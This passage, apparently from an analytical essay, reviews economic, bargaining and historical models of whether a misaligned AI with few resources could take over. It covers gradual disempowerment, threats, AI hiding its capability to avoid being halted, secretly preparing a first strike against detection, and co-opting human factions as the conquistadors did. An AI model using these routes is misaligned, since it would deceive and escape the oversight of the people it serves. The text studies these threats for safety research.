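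Gans acknowledged that his reassuring result fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals. It also fails if the AI can build successors that reliably share those goals. Research that helps people align AI could therefore remove the AI's reason for restraint. An AI that can copy itself may also have less need for a specialist with different goals.

The half of the model in which the AI takes over also has a weakness. Gans ruled out coalitions, so the AI can overpower people one at a time while stronger people watch. People who held most of the world's resources would have strong reason to join forces after the first thefts. The model shows how an AI could go from having nothing to having everything in a world without collective defence, but that assumption hardly fits Christiano's example.

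### Whether keeping people in control costs something once or for ever

People could also lose influence without any theft or war. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even small, steady improvements in AI could weaken people's hold on the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems depend on them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence could fade.

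Competition drives much of this process. A company or country that keeps people closely involved in its decisions may lose to one that doesn't. If so, keeping people in control means accepting slower growth for as long as the competition lasts, and even a small difference in growth rates can eventually reduce a majority share of resources to a minority share.

One critic of the paper replied in an online discussion that solving alignment would prevent most of this. People own capital today, and if each owner had a capable AI that faithfully represented their interests, it could invest and bargain as well as any other AI. Owners who saved should then keep the same expected share of influence, even if they never worked again. The critic accepted that power might become very unequal and that the change could involve a lot of death and destruction, but didn't expect people as a whole to lose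 control.

A defender of the paper answered with the example of two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One spends $5,000 on a person and $5,000 on five AI workers, while the other spends all $10,000 on ten AI workers. If an AI worker produces as much as a person, the first company produces as much as six workers and the second as much as ten. Investors will prefer the second, which can cut its prices and drive the first out of business.

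This is a good argument that people will lose their jobs, but not that they will lose control. People could own both companies, and the AI workers in the second could do exactly what its owners want. The defender came to describe the likely result as a few people keeping control and most losing it. That could be terrible for most people, but it wouldn't put misaligned AI in control.

#### The cost of keeping people alive

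The two sides also disagreed about how much it costs to support people. The critic estimated that feeding everybody costs about 1% of the world's economic output, and expected that share to fall as AI made the economy larger. The defender thought this standard was too low, because giving people today's comforts would take roughly all of today's output. The defender also expected a period when AI could make better use of the land and energy that people need.

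A cost that continues forever can have the same long-run effect as a one-time loss. Suppose people's wealth would grow at rate g if they spent nothing, but they spend a fixed amount c each year on staying alive and comfortable. In the long run, they end up with as much as if they had paid c/g once at the start. If c is 1% of their initial wealth and g is 10% a year, they lose a tenth of their eventual wealth. In Christiano's example, this would raise the AI's share from 1% to about 1.1%.

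The same spending reduces eventual wealth much more when growth is slow. If people spent 5% of their initial wealth each year and their remaining wealth grew at 10%, they would eventually have half as much as if they had spent nothing. At 5% growth, their wealth would never increase. This supports the defender's worry about the transition, when people are still expensive relative to the size of the economy.

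If people always spend the same percentage of their wealth, rather than a fixed amount, their growth rate is permanently lower and an AI that spends nothing will overtake them. The long-run outcome therefore depends on whether people would be satisfied with a fixed standard of living, even a very high one, or would want it to rise with the economy.

#### The cost of alignment

The critic saw a similar disagreement about the alignment tax. One side expected people to keep bearing it, while the critic thought they might bear it once and then keep up. The critic illustrated this with a race between two AI companies. The reckless company only wants its AI systems and their descendants to have power. The careful company wants the people who run it to stay in control. The winner takes everything, and the careful company is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months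 ahead.

If alignment is already solved, the careful company has almost a 1/2 chance of winning. Its AI can seek power exactly as its rival's does, while leaving the final decisions to people and using very few resources to keep them alive.

If alignment isn't solved, the careful company might stop for a month to work on it, with a 50% chance of solving it. It then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens in two cases out of six. Half of those wins are useless to it because its own AI turns out to be misaligned. Its chance of success is therefore 2/6 × 1/2, or 1/6, which is a third of its original chance.

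That is a heavy loss, but the critic regarded it as a one-time loss, because once the company has an AI that is trying to help people stay in control, that AI can help keep its successors aligned. The critic also thought the problem in this example should be called misalignment and indifference to it, rather than "gradual disempowerment". If the people running the reckless company had cared about staying in control, the two companies could have agreed to slow down.

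The loss would be much worse if the careful company faced the same delay and risk again. Suppose the second generation of AI required another month's delay and brought another 50% chance of failure. The company would then need a lead of more than two months and two successes, so its chance would be 1/6 × 1/4, or about 4%. After a third month's delay it would have no chance, because its lead can't be longer than three months.

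Delays matter less if both sides survive and keep growing. If people's resources double every year, a month's delay leaves them with about 6% less than they would otherwise have had. If they lose a month every year, their growth rate falls by a twelfth. A misaligned AI that began with 1% of resources and never paused would have less than 2% after ten years, but it would catch up with people after about 80 years. If resources doubled every month instead, one month's delay would leave people with half of what they would otherwise have had.

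The critic's example therefore shows that a one-time alignment tax is possible and can be survived, but not that the tax would apply only once. That depends on whether aligned AI can reliably produce aligned successors, and the 50% chance in the example is an assumption.

David Johnston's 2026 model for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, divides the AI work that goes into building new AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative pool. Johnston assumed, partly on the basis of the strategy-stealing assumption, that both pools are equally good at reproducing themselves. In the model, cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative AI by accident, but the reverse doesn't happen. People and cooperative AI find and correct some of the uncooperative work.

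With Johnston's central estimates, the uncooperative pool grows from 5% of the total to about 25% and stays there. It would settle at the same share wherever it started. In a simpler example, 1% of the resources serving people passes to misaligned AI each year, and people recover 9% of the resources misaligned AI holds. Misaligned AI ends up with 10% of the total whether it starts with 1% or half. Steady transfers can therefore make later influence independent of present resources, even if neither side's resources grow faster than the other's.

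Johnston's 25% is not a prediction. In about a third of the futures he sampled, the uncooperative share stayed below 10%. His model also assumes that all AI misbehaviour can pass itself on to later systems, which he says isn't true today. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would be around 1.5%.

#### Who the AI serves

The growth gap that worries Kulveit and colleagues matters only if it lasts a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their scenario and of Atoosa Kasirzadeh's similar one, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If a war, a crash or a political backlash stopped that progress, the gap might close before people had lost much. But an interruption could also set people back more than AI, so the objection makes the outcome less certain but doesn't show that it would be safe.

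Aligned AI could make an agreement to slow down more likely by warning its owners that they were in a race nobody wanted. In the online discussion, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* called this a good objection but doubted that agreements would be easy to reach when companies, political factions and countries were all competing at once. Slower change would make it harder to tell a power grab from an ordinary effort to keep up.

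The co-author described a government that builds a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Some officials want it to care about world peace and others want it to put their country first, so they give it a muddled mixture of instructions, which rival factions keep trying to rewrite. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one part of the government, and everyone else permanently loses influence.

The critic agreed that this could be a catastrophe. An AI that served a badly designed institution would be misaligned with most people even if it followed its instructions perfectly. The critic was optimistic about AI systems that represent individual people, while the paper's defenders expected many systems to serve governments and companies that care less about people than they appear to. In either case, people might own 99% of the world's resources on paper, but they would have 99% of the influence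 only if the AI systems managing those resources answered to them.

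## Models of bargaining, threats and conflict

Owning 99% of the world's resources gives people 99% of the future only if nobody can take or destroy what they own. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano doubts that powerful agents would each control a slice of the universe and decide independently what to do with it. He expects them to have opportunities to trade, and thinks they may also care what others do with their slices or be able to fight destructive wars. They would then have to bargain, and what each party got would depend on what would happen if they failed to agree.

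### The disagreement point

Economists call the outcome of failed talks the disagreement point. In the solution that John Nash proposed in 1950, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If two parties divide a fixed prize and value every part of it equally, each gets what it would have had without an agreement, plus half of their combined gain from agreeing. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that the theory does not require the disagreement point to match what a party had before it met the other.

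Suppose a misaligned AI would keep its 1% and people their 99% if talks failed. Agreement saves nothing, so the shares stay at 1% and 99%. If failure would destroy everything, both sides would be left with nothing, and Nash's solution gives each of them half, whatever they owned before. Between these extremes, if failure would destroy a fraction f of what each side owns, the AI's share of the agreement is

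0.01 + 0.49f

A conflict that would destroy a tenth of everything therefore gives the AI about 6%, and one that would destroy half gives it about 25%.

The even split treats humanity as a single bargainer. If 99 human groups and the AI each had a veto, and failure to agree would destroy everything, the same solution would give each of the 100 parties 1%. The theory doesn't settle whether to count humanity as one party or many.

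The even split also depends on how much each side values a larger share. If people valued their share in proportion to its square root, they would get a third and the AI two-thirds. People who would be fairly content with a small share have less reason to hold out for more, so they bargain less well.

### Threats that a majority can't copy

In Christiano's example, X-agents hold 99% of resources and Y-agents hold 1%. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and he says the X-agents cannot copy this strategy.

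The X-agents may well be able to destroy the world too, but threatening to do so would achieve nothing, because the Y-agents' threat has already reduced both sides' disagreement payoffs to zero. The X-agents also have far more to lose. If the Y-agents commit to their threat, they risk their 1% for a chance of 50%, which is worth doing if the chance of refusal is below 98%. If the X-agents demanded the last 1% in the same way, they would risk 99% to gain 1%, which is worth doing only if the chance of refusal is below 1%.

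The threat is weak because the Y-agents would lose the 1% they already have by carrying it out. If they are free to reconsider after a refusal, they will prefer to keep that 1%. They could make the threat credible by building a device that would destroy the world automatically. An AI whose code others could read and understand might commit itself without such a device, since the technology that makes its promises believable would also make its threats believable. Agents who would prefer an empty universe don't need to commit themselves, because they lose nothing by carrying out the threat.

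The X-agents could respond by committing never to give in. If the Y-agents knew this in advance, the threat would gain them nothing. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, and if both did so without knowing that the other had, the Y-agents would destroy the world. A large human majority might find it especially hard to convince anyone that it would accept extinction rather than give up half its resources. It would do better to keep small groups from acquiring the means to destroy everything.

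The example doesn't establish that 1% of the world's resources could ever buy such means.

An AI might also manipulate a rival's beliefs about the disagreement point. In the discussion under the essay, Dai described how an AI could exploit a rival that copied its beliefs as well as its plans. The AI would look for a claim that, if true, would make it likely to win a future war, and that the rival couldn't check with its human users. It would adopt the claim, wait for the rival to do the same, and then ask for a deal that reflected its supposed strength. Christiano wasn't sure he understood the example, but he thought, as in his earlier answer about literal copying, that people are protected if their AI judges the evidence for itself.

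### Recklessness and shared safety

A party can also gain by taking risks with other people's resources. The eighth failure Christiano describes concerns agents who don't care whether the world is destroyed, and who can therefore use productive but dangerous technologies that cautious agents avoid. They can also strengthen their bargaining position by making commitments that risk sacrificing part of the universe.

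A small party may take such risks even if it wants the world to survive, because most of what it puts at risk belongs to others. Suppose a technology doubles its user's resources but has a 10% chance of destroying everything. If the AI with 1% of resources uses it, the AI's share rises to about 2%, or 1.8% after allowing for the risk. The AI gains, while people's expected share falls from 99% to about 88%. If people used the technology instead, their share would rise to 99.5%, but that is only about 90% after allowing for the risk, so they would not use it.

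Christiano doesn't think recklessness matters much. Causing extinction on purpose seems much easier to him than causing it by accident, and he doesn't think the people trying to do it are so rare that accidents are the greater danger. He adds that this is a fact about current technology and that he could easily be wrong about it. Dai points out that some people want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and could build AI systems with that goal. Christiano agrees that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage, and that this advantage might deserve a separate place on his list.

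Finnveden noted a less obvious advantage for small groups, which is that they have less reason to contribute to measures that prevent extinction, even though everyone benefits. Suppose a measure uses 0.05% of the world's resources and lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. People with 99% of resources would save an expected 0.99% of the world's resources, far more than the measure uses, so they have reason to provide everything it needs. An AI with the other 1% would save only 0.01%, so it would leave the measure to people.

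If an AI held 1% of all resources and people spent 5% of theirs on shared safety once, the AI's share would rise to only about 1.05%. But if people had to spend 5% every year and the AI spent nothing, its resources would equal theirs in about 90 years. A majority can avoid this by taxing everyone, including the AI, to pay for safety, provided it can find the AI's assets.

### When an AI needs people

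Threats help a small party that can do a lot of damage. A weak party may also do well if the strong one needs it, and many people hope AI systems will keep needing human workers and institutions. Mohseni tested this hope with a bargaining model, judging outcomes by whether people end up better off than they were before AI, not by whether they keep their share of resources.

People and the AI divide one unit of resources, and people get a share x. Their payoff is

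1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive AI makes the resources in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, which gives them a payoff of about 0.63. With AI, they can reach the same payoff with a share of only 1/s. If s is 10, they need a tenth of the resources.

The AI has its own goal, and its output depends on its capability, the resources it keeps, and whether people get a minimum share. If they get less, their work and institutions collapse, and the AI produces only a fraction θ of what it otherwise would. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence, which is 0 if the AI can produce nothing without people and 1 if it doesn't need them.

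If talks fail, people lose a fraction δ of their pre-AI payoff, perhaps because the AI outbids them for land and energy. The AI loses a fraction γ of the output it could have produced with all the resources. The bargain therefore depends partly on how much damage each side can do to the other, as in Christiano's example.

An AI that cares nothing for people will give them at most the value of their help, which is 1 − θ, plus whatever it would pay to avoid the damage, which is γ. People can stay above their pre-AI level only if

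1 − θ + γ > 1/s

The table applies this condition when the minimum share that keeps human institutions going is 5%.

| AI's independence (θ) | Most the AI would give for people's help | Output people must be able to destroy if s = 3 | Output people must be able to destroy if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | None | None |
| 0.8 | 20% | More than 13% | None |
| 0.95 | 5% | More than 28% | More than 5% |
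| 1 | 0% | More than 33% | More than 10% |

The condition for exchange alone doesn't depend on the AI's capability. A more capable AI produces more both with and without people's help, so it has no reason to offer them a larger share.

The same damage is a smaller share of a more capable AI's output. If people can destroy 20 units, that is a fifth of the output of an AI that can produce 100 units, but only a fiftieth for one that can produce 1,000. When s is 10, people need a tenth of the resources, so their ability to do this damage protects them against the first AI but not the second. It would protect them against the second if s rose above 50, because they would then need less than a fiftieth of the resources. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI improves people's productivity as fast as its own.

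These conditions show only that an acceptable deal exists. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, for example because it is more patient or faster, it gives people just enough to keep them working or stop them from walking away. With s at 10 and a minimum share of 5%, people could end up with about 62% of their pre-AI payoff even if the AI depended on them completely.

If several AIs bid for people's help, their competition would raise the human share to 1 − θ, but no higher. People also compete with one another, so if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut each other until the seller gets only its disagreement payoff.

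A group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as chips, does much better. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls such a supply and doesn't need the AI's goodwill until θ passes 0.92, while everyone else already depends on it when θ is 0.5. This difference comes from assuming that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and loses more in a conflict.

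The model tests the proportionality claim only indirectly, because nobody starts out owning anything and all the resources are up for negotiation. With s at 10, people who got 11% of the resources would count as better off than before AI, even though going from 99% to 11% would mean losing most of their influence. If secure ownership guaranteed people their 99% when talks failed, they would have nothing to fear from the bargain. Mohseni accepts that people would keep their pre-AI level if an AI that didn't need them also took nothing from them, but expects an AI with insatiable goals to want what they have.

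### How much an independent AI must care

Once the AI needs nobody and people can't hurt it, they depend on it caring about them. Mohseni measures how much the AI cares with α, the weight it puts on people's payoff. When α is 0, the AI cares only about its own output, and when α is 1, it cares only about people.

If an AI could produce 100 units with all the resources and s is 10, it must give up 10 units of output to restore people to their pre-AI level, which is a human payoff of 0.63. It will do so only if it values people's payoff at least about 16 times as much as its own output, so α must be at least 0.94. If it could produce 1,000 units, α would have to be at least 0.994. The exact numbers depend on the units used for the two payoffs, but with any units, the minimum α approaches 1 as capability grows and s stays the same.

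This result depends on the AI's goals being insatiable. If the AI's use for extra resources grows no faster than people's, α doesn't have to rise. In the example, if s increased tenfold along with the AI's output, α could stay at 0.94. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings. People needed an α of at least 0.9 in about 42% of them when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and in none when it didn't. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

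An AI with modest goals might therefore treat people well while giving up little. Mohseni attributes an argument of this kind to Matthew Barnett's 2024 essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*, and agrees with it for people who want only goods and services. People who also want to be able to correct the AI are harder to satisfy. The better their corrections work, the more the AI loses by allowing them, so it must care more about people to accept them. Anyone who wants long-run influence, and not just a comfortable life, is harder to satisfy for the same reason.

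People might stop AI development before they lose their leverage. In a two-period version of the model, they stop it if they expect a worse bargain later than they could get now. This may leave both sides worse off, since a more capable AI could have given people more and still kept more for itself. The AI can prevent a wasteful halt by promising people a share in advance, but only if something will force it to keep the promise once it is stronger.

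Partial alignment can make wasteful halts more common. In Mohseni's example, people halt wastefully in 65% of possible later situations if the AI doesn't care about them, and in 86% if α, which measures how much it cares, is 0.8. The moderately caring AI gives people such a good deal in the first period that they have more to protect. The wasteful halts disappear once α is above about 0.995.

### Which variants spread

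Developers copy, change and retire AI systems, so the average AI may come to care less about people than the first one did. Mohseni assumes that variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Under this assumption, an aligned variant that leaves 10% of its resources to people grows more slowly than a misaligned one that leaves them nothing.

Sanctions can cancel this advantage. If monitors take half the resources of every misaligned variant they catch, they must catch at least 20% of these variants to cancel it. At 20%, the expected loss is 10%, which matches what the aligned variants give away. Monitors can include developers who retire a bad system or customers who stop using it.

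If the monitors are AIs from the same population, they get worse at catching misaligned variants as those variants spread among them. Suppose they would catch 80% of misaligned variants if all the monitors were aligned. Misaligned variants would then die out if they started with less than 75% of the population's resources and take over completely if they started with more. Their initial share therefore affects the outcome, but their final influence isn't proportional to it.

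In another version of the model, there are no sanctions and people live on what AIs choose to give them. One insufficiently aligned AI with any resources is then enough to eventually bring people down to their pre-AI level or below. It keeps everything while the others give, so it ends up owning nearly all resources. This result shows a serious risk in relying on gifts, but it is less relevant to Christiano's case, where people own 99% of resources themselves and can reinvest them.

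### Peace, property and trade

Most conflicts of interest don't end in war, because war destroys things that the parties could have divided. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies the standard model of this idea to humans and AI. In the model, the winner of a war takes everything that is left. If the AI has a 30% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the total, the AI can expect 24% from fighting and humans 56%. Any peaceful split that gives the AI between 24% and 44% is therefore better for both sides than war.

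In this kind of peace, each side's share depends on its chance of winning a conflict rather than on the resources it owns. An AI with 1% of resources and a 30% chance of victory could ask for at least 24 times its proportional share. Owning most of the resources protects the majority only if something makes seizing them unattractive.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law gives people and AI systems reasons for conflict. Companies own their AI systems, and a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals has a strong reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means disabling the other side.

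One proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. Courts couldn't enforce a mutual promise not to destroy each other, because the destroyed side couldn't sue. But they could enforce ordinary deals, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Since these deals would benefit both sides, each would have a reason not to attack and lose all the later ones.

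For example, suppose an AI could gain 50 units by attacking, while trade with people brings it 3 units a year, and it values each year's income 5% less than the previous year's. Trade is then worth 60 units, so the AI doesn't attack. If people contributed only 2 units a year, trade would be worth 40 and the AI would attack.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be switched off would do less for peace between people and AI than trade would. People couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AI became more capable, and the AI would gain from it roughly what people lost, whereas trade increases the total available to both.

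Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many assume. Even an AI that is better at every task may pay people to do some of them, so that it can spend its time on more valuable work. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people's help is worth something to the AI, whereas people need it to be worth more than the share of resources they live on. Salib and Goldstein exclude from their argument AIs so capable that they neither need people nor risk anything by attacking them.

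As Mohseni summarises it, the economist Robin Hanson's 2009 essay *Prefer law to values* argues that the most important thing is a law that all parties accept, under which people could live on retirement income from what they own, without needing to work. Supporters of this view argue that AIs would want the same law for themselves, because an AI that can earn a fortune honestly has little to gain by weakening the rules that protect it. They add that such an AI will become obsolete one day, and that if AIs took the property of one outdated group, each of them would have to wonder whether it was next.

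That reasoning is plausible if AIs have diverse goals and none can dominate the rest. But AIs could agree to take only from humans, since humans and machines are easy to tell apart. They would refrain only if they doubted that the taking would stop with humans. Mohseni adds that once people have no leverage, someone else must enforce the law for them. If the enforcer is an AI, people again depend on its values.

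If such a law held, the disagreement point would be what each side owned, and bargaining would leave the shares at 1% and 99%. AIs could still increase their share by saving more or investing better.

### Why they might fight anyway

The bargaining model predicts peace only if the parties agree about who would win and can trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are unusually likely to fail on both counts.

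Suppose the AI thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a war, people think it has a 20% chance, and war would destroy 20% of everything. The AI expects to get 48% by fighting, so it won't accept less. People expect to get 64% by fighting, so they won't offer more than 36%. No deal satisfies both, although they would find one if they agreed on the AI's chance of winning.

Goldstein gives many reasons to expect such a gap. Humans and AIs have no past wars with each other to learn from, and multiple-choice test scores are a poor guide to performance in battle. Biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on machines. People may be overconfident because they can't imagine AI systems as independent agents. Either side may also bluff, which is easier when nobody can measure the AI's strength.

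Trust is difficult because AI is likely to keep getting stronger. Suppose that fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake. If the AI has a 10% chance of winning today, people who fight now can expect 72% of everything. If its chance will rise to 60%, people who wait can expect at most 52%, because the AI will then be able to get 48% by fighting. The AI could offer them better terms now, but it can't prove that it will honour them later. If the future matters much more than the present, people do better by attacking now, and an AI that expects this may attack first.

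Some compromises would change the balance of power. An AI would gain power if people let it improve itself a little, and lose power if it accepted an off switch. Goldstein compares this to two countries bargaining over a hill that would give its owner a military advantage.

He also worries that a limited war would become total. Enemies often stop short of crossing an obvious line, such as a coast or the use of nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to do the same. An AI may have no territory or civilians, so the two sides would share fewer such lines.

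These arguments imply that war is more likely than the simple model suggests, but they don't establish how likely. Goldstein limits them to AIs with roughly human-level power, because he thinks bargaining models are of little use when one party is as weak as an ant facing a human. He suggests measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth and giving AIs a place in democratic institutions. Better measurement would help people and AIs agree on each side's odds of winning a war, and a cap would make it easier to keep agreements made now.

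### First strikes and the majority's power to stop them

In Christiano's argument, human groups can use any strategy the AI could use, but they can't copy one whose first step destroys them. A misaligned AI with 1% of resources might hide its intentions, prepare an attack and strike before anyone knew it was an enemy. People could have carried out the same attack with far more resources, but only if they had known whom to attack. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case if the AI knows a contest is under way and people don't.

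Christiano's main answer is that a large majority could stop the AI, for instance by shutting it down. If removing the AI would take 5% of the world's resources, none of the 99 human groups could supply that alone, but if they shared the work, each would contribute about 0.05%.

People can stop the AI only if they find it in time. Suppose it needs ten years to prepare an attack that would certainly succeed, and loses everything if people discover it first. If they have a 20% chance of discovering it each year, it has about an 11% chance of staying hidden for ten years and taking everything. If the yearly chance is 2%, it has about an 82% chance. Its expected influence therefore depends on secrecy and surveillance, and hardly at all on how much it owns. That influence would match its 1% of resources only if people had about a 37% chance of finding it each year.

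Assuming that an attack is certain to succeed favours the AI. A real attack might fail, and the AI would have to prepare it without help from anyone who might report it. People might also keep backups and spread out their defences so that no single strike could destroy them all, which would leave the survivors with most of the world's resources to fight with.

A policy of stopping dangerous AI also affects how AIs behave before anyone detects them. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Mohseni shows that all highly capable AIs would then hide their ability, including aligned ones that want to keep working, if highly capable AIs aren't too common and each expects to gain more from hiding than it loses. People then couldn't infer whether an AI was misaligned from evidence that it had hidden its ability. Mohseni therefore recommends against basing the decision to halt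 an AI on its capability alone.

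## Historical cases of influence out of proportion to resources

In models of bargaining and conflict, a party with few resources can gain a lot through threats or a surprise attack. There are real examples from the early sixteenth century, when a few hundred Spaniards brought down the two largest empires in the Americas. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote about them in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He was responding to the view, which he attributed to Christiano and others, that nobody can take over the world without first becoming more powerful than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo concluded that a small group can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if its technology and strategy are only somewhat better than its opponents'.

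### Three conquests

| Commander | Europeans in his force | Opponents | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | Aztec empire, several million people | Two years to take the capital |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 | Inca empire, much bigger than the Aztec one | Months to capture the emperor, 40 years to control the region |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | States and port cities around the Indian Ocean | Seven years to take the main ports |

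Other sources support the figures for the Americas. National Geographic's *Guns, germs, and horses brought Cortés victory over the mighty Aztec empire* (2016) gives Cortés 500 soldiers, about 100 sailors and 16 horses when he set out in 1519. PBS's *The Fall of the Aztecs* lists 530 Europeans besides the sailors, several hundred Cuban Indians and some Africans, so the whole party may have numbered around a thousand. Lockhart (2022), in *The Men of Cajamarca*, reports that 168 Spaniards seized the Inca emperor in November 1532, while PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* gives 164. The figures for Afonso are less reliable because Kokotajlo took them from Wikipedia.

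Cortés entered Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. He then had to leave for the coast to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition. When he returned, the city was rebelling. He escaped with heavy losses, took refuge in the city-state of Tlaxcala, and came back in 1521 with a huge army of local allies. Pizarro promised the Inca emperor Atahualpa that he came in peace, ambushed him, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. Afonso had the narrower aim of holding the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean.

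### How large their advantage was

Kokotajlo attributes these victories to technology and experience. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men could still be killed and the guns took about two minutes to reload. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he compared his guesses with a long nineteenth-century history of the conquests and came to rank horses as the most important technology, followed by steel armour and weapons. Guns mattered less. The small ships that Cortés built on the lake around Tenochtitlán may have been necessary to take the city.

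One reader disputed that the technological gap was modest, quoting a military historian who thought horses, steel or disciplined formations would each probably have been enough to overwhelm American armies. By that account, a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. The historian also described Portuguese warships as practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. If he is right, the conquests show what a small group can do with a very large military advantage, which is less surprising than Kokotajlo's conclusion.

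Kokotajlo agreed that technology was the main factor. But in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave after further reading, he pointed out that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour and that they were nearly wiped out several times. He also doubted that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. This thought experiment can't show how much of the Spaniards' success came from their equipment.

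There is better evidence that experience helped the conquistadors. Cortés had taken part in the conquest of Cuba, and Pizarro interviewed Cortés before leaving for Peru. The Incas had heard nothing about the fall of the Aztecs. They let Pizarro through their defences, came unarmed to meet him, and kept obeying their emperor after Pizarro captured him.

According to PBS, Atahualpa received reports on the Spaniards almost hourly, but he and his advisers thought his brother Huáscar, his rival in a civil war, was the greater threat. EBSCO's *Pizarro Conquers the Incas in Peru* suggests that he could have destroyed Pizarro's men in a mountain ambush. The Incas therefore had a strategy that might have worked but didn't see that they needed it. A majority can lose this way even if it has a good reply to everything the minority might do.

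### The allies who did most of the fighting

The historian Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press) that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the force that besieged the Aztec capital. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, like the Aztecs, and many had been subjects of the empire. Kokotajlo gives similar figures, with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies facing 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

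The siege was therefore a war between two alliances of roughly similar size, and either might have been expected to win. The Spaniards' eventual rule over the other 99% of their own alliance still needs explaining. They did not yet rule these allies when the city fell. Restall describes the city-states of Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco as poised to consolidate power in the region, and dates the end of the conquest to 1547, after another 26 years of campaigns. Even in those campaigns, local fighters outnumbered the Spaniards they fought beside.

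The Tlaxcaltecs joined Cortés for their own reasons. They had resisted the Aztecs for decades, and they fought the Spaniards before deciding to help them. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains why they expected a different result from the alliance. A dominant city in central Mexico usually taxed its subjects but didn't try to control their politics or religion directly, whereas Spain was starting to build an empire that did. The parties in Acemoglu and colleagues' model refuse to join an alliance that will later turn on them. The Tlaxcaltecs couldn't judge that risk correctly because they misunderstood what kind of empire their allies came from.

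In a later account, Kokotajlo describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings more allies for the next battle. An AI might likewise advise one human faction against others and gradually become that faction's real ruler. The AI would need only enough resources to be useful to the faction, which would supply the rest.

Allies also make it hard to say what share of resources the conquerors had. Cortés's 500 men were a tiny fraction of Mexico's population, but they claimed to represent a powerful kingdom, and more Spaniards kept arriving. Kokotajlo replies that Spain as a whole was never close to fighting the war. The Spaniards' share must lie between the resources of 500 men and those of all Spain, but nobody has estimated it.

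He also argues that the slow pace of colonial rule matters less than when the conquered people lost their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if the worst consequences came a century later. This is a sensible standard for judging an AI takeover too, but historians would have to agree on when that chance disappeared. Restall's account suggests it was some time after 1521.

### What disease contributed

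Matthew Barnett, who commented on the AI Impacts post, thought disease was the main cause of the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox and measles, while Native Americans had none and had few diseases of their own to pass back. Christiano's example of an AI that releases an engineered plague also gives one side a destructive advantage that the other can't match, and Barnett thought this was the possibility that deserved study.

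Kokotajlo answered that if a small force conquers a region 10,000 times its size after disease has reduced the region's strength by 90%, it has still beaten an opponent 1,000 times as strong as itself. Barnett replied that a civilisation that loses 90% of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses and many of the survivors are sick or looking after the sick.

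The order of events in Mexico supports Kokotajlo's argument. Cortés had controlled the emperor for months before smallpox arrived, and the disease killed his allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo thought Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%. Barnett has the better case in Peru, where smallpox killed the previous emperor and his chosen heir several years before Pizarro's invasion. Their deaths started the civil war that distracted Atahualpa.

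Afonso didn't benefit from disease, but he also didn't conquer any large empires. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of a book by the political scientist Jason Sharman, reports a similar pattern across three centuries. Before about 1800, western Europeans built large land empires only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military superiority. In the same period, the Ottomans, Mughals and Chinese built huge empires. The Europeans' technological lead was enough to capture ports, but apparently not to take over large Asian states.

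### How often small groups fail

Kokotajlo denied that he had picked only successes. The Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, and he had predicted a third case before he came across Afonso. But he was looking for another conqueror, so finding one doesn't show how many would-be conquerors failed. After his talk, someone asked him about failures, and he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died.

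According to an extract from a history of the conquest on the blog Far Outliers (2012), failed Spanish expeditions, including early attempts to conquer Yucatán and a journey into Amazonia, outnumbered successful ones. Steel weapons repeatedly kept the Spaniards alive only until local allies rescued them. A reader of Kokotajlo's predictions wrote that the Portuguese achieved nothing of note in Japan and even less in China.

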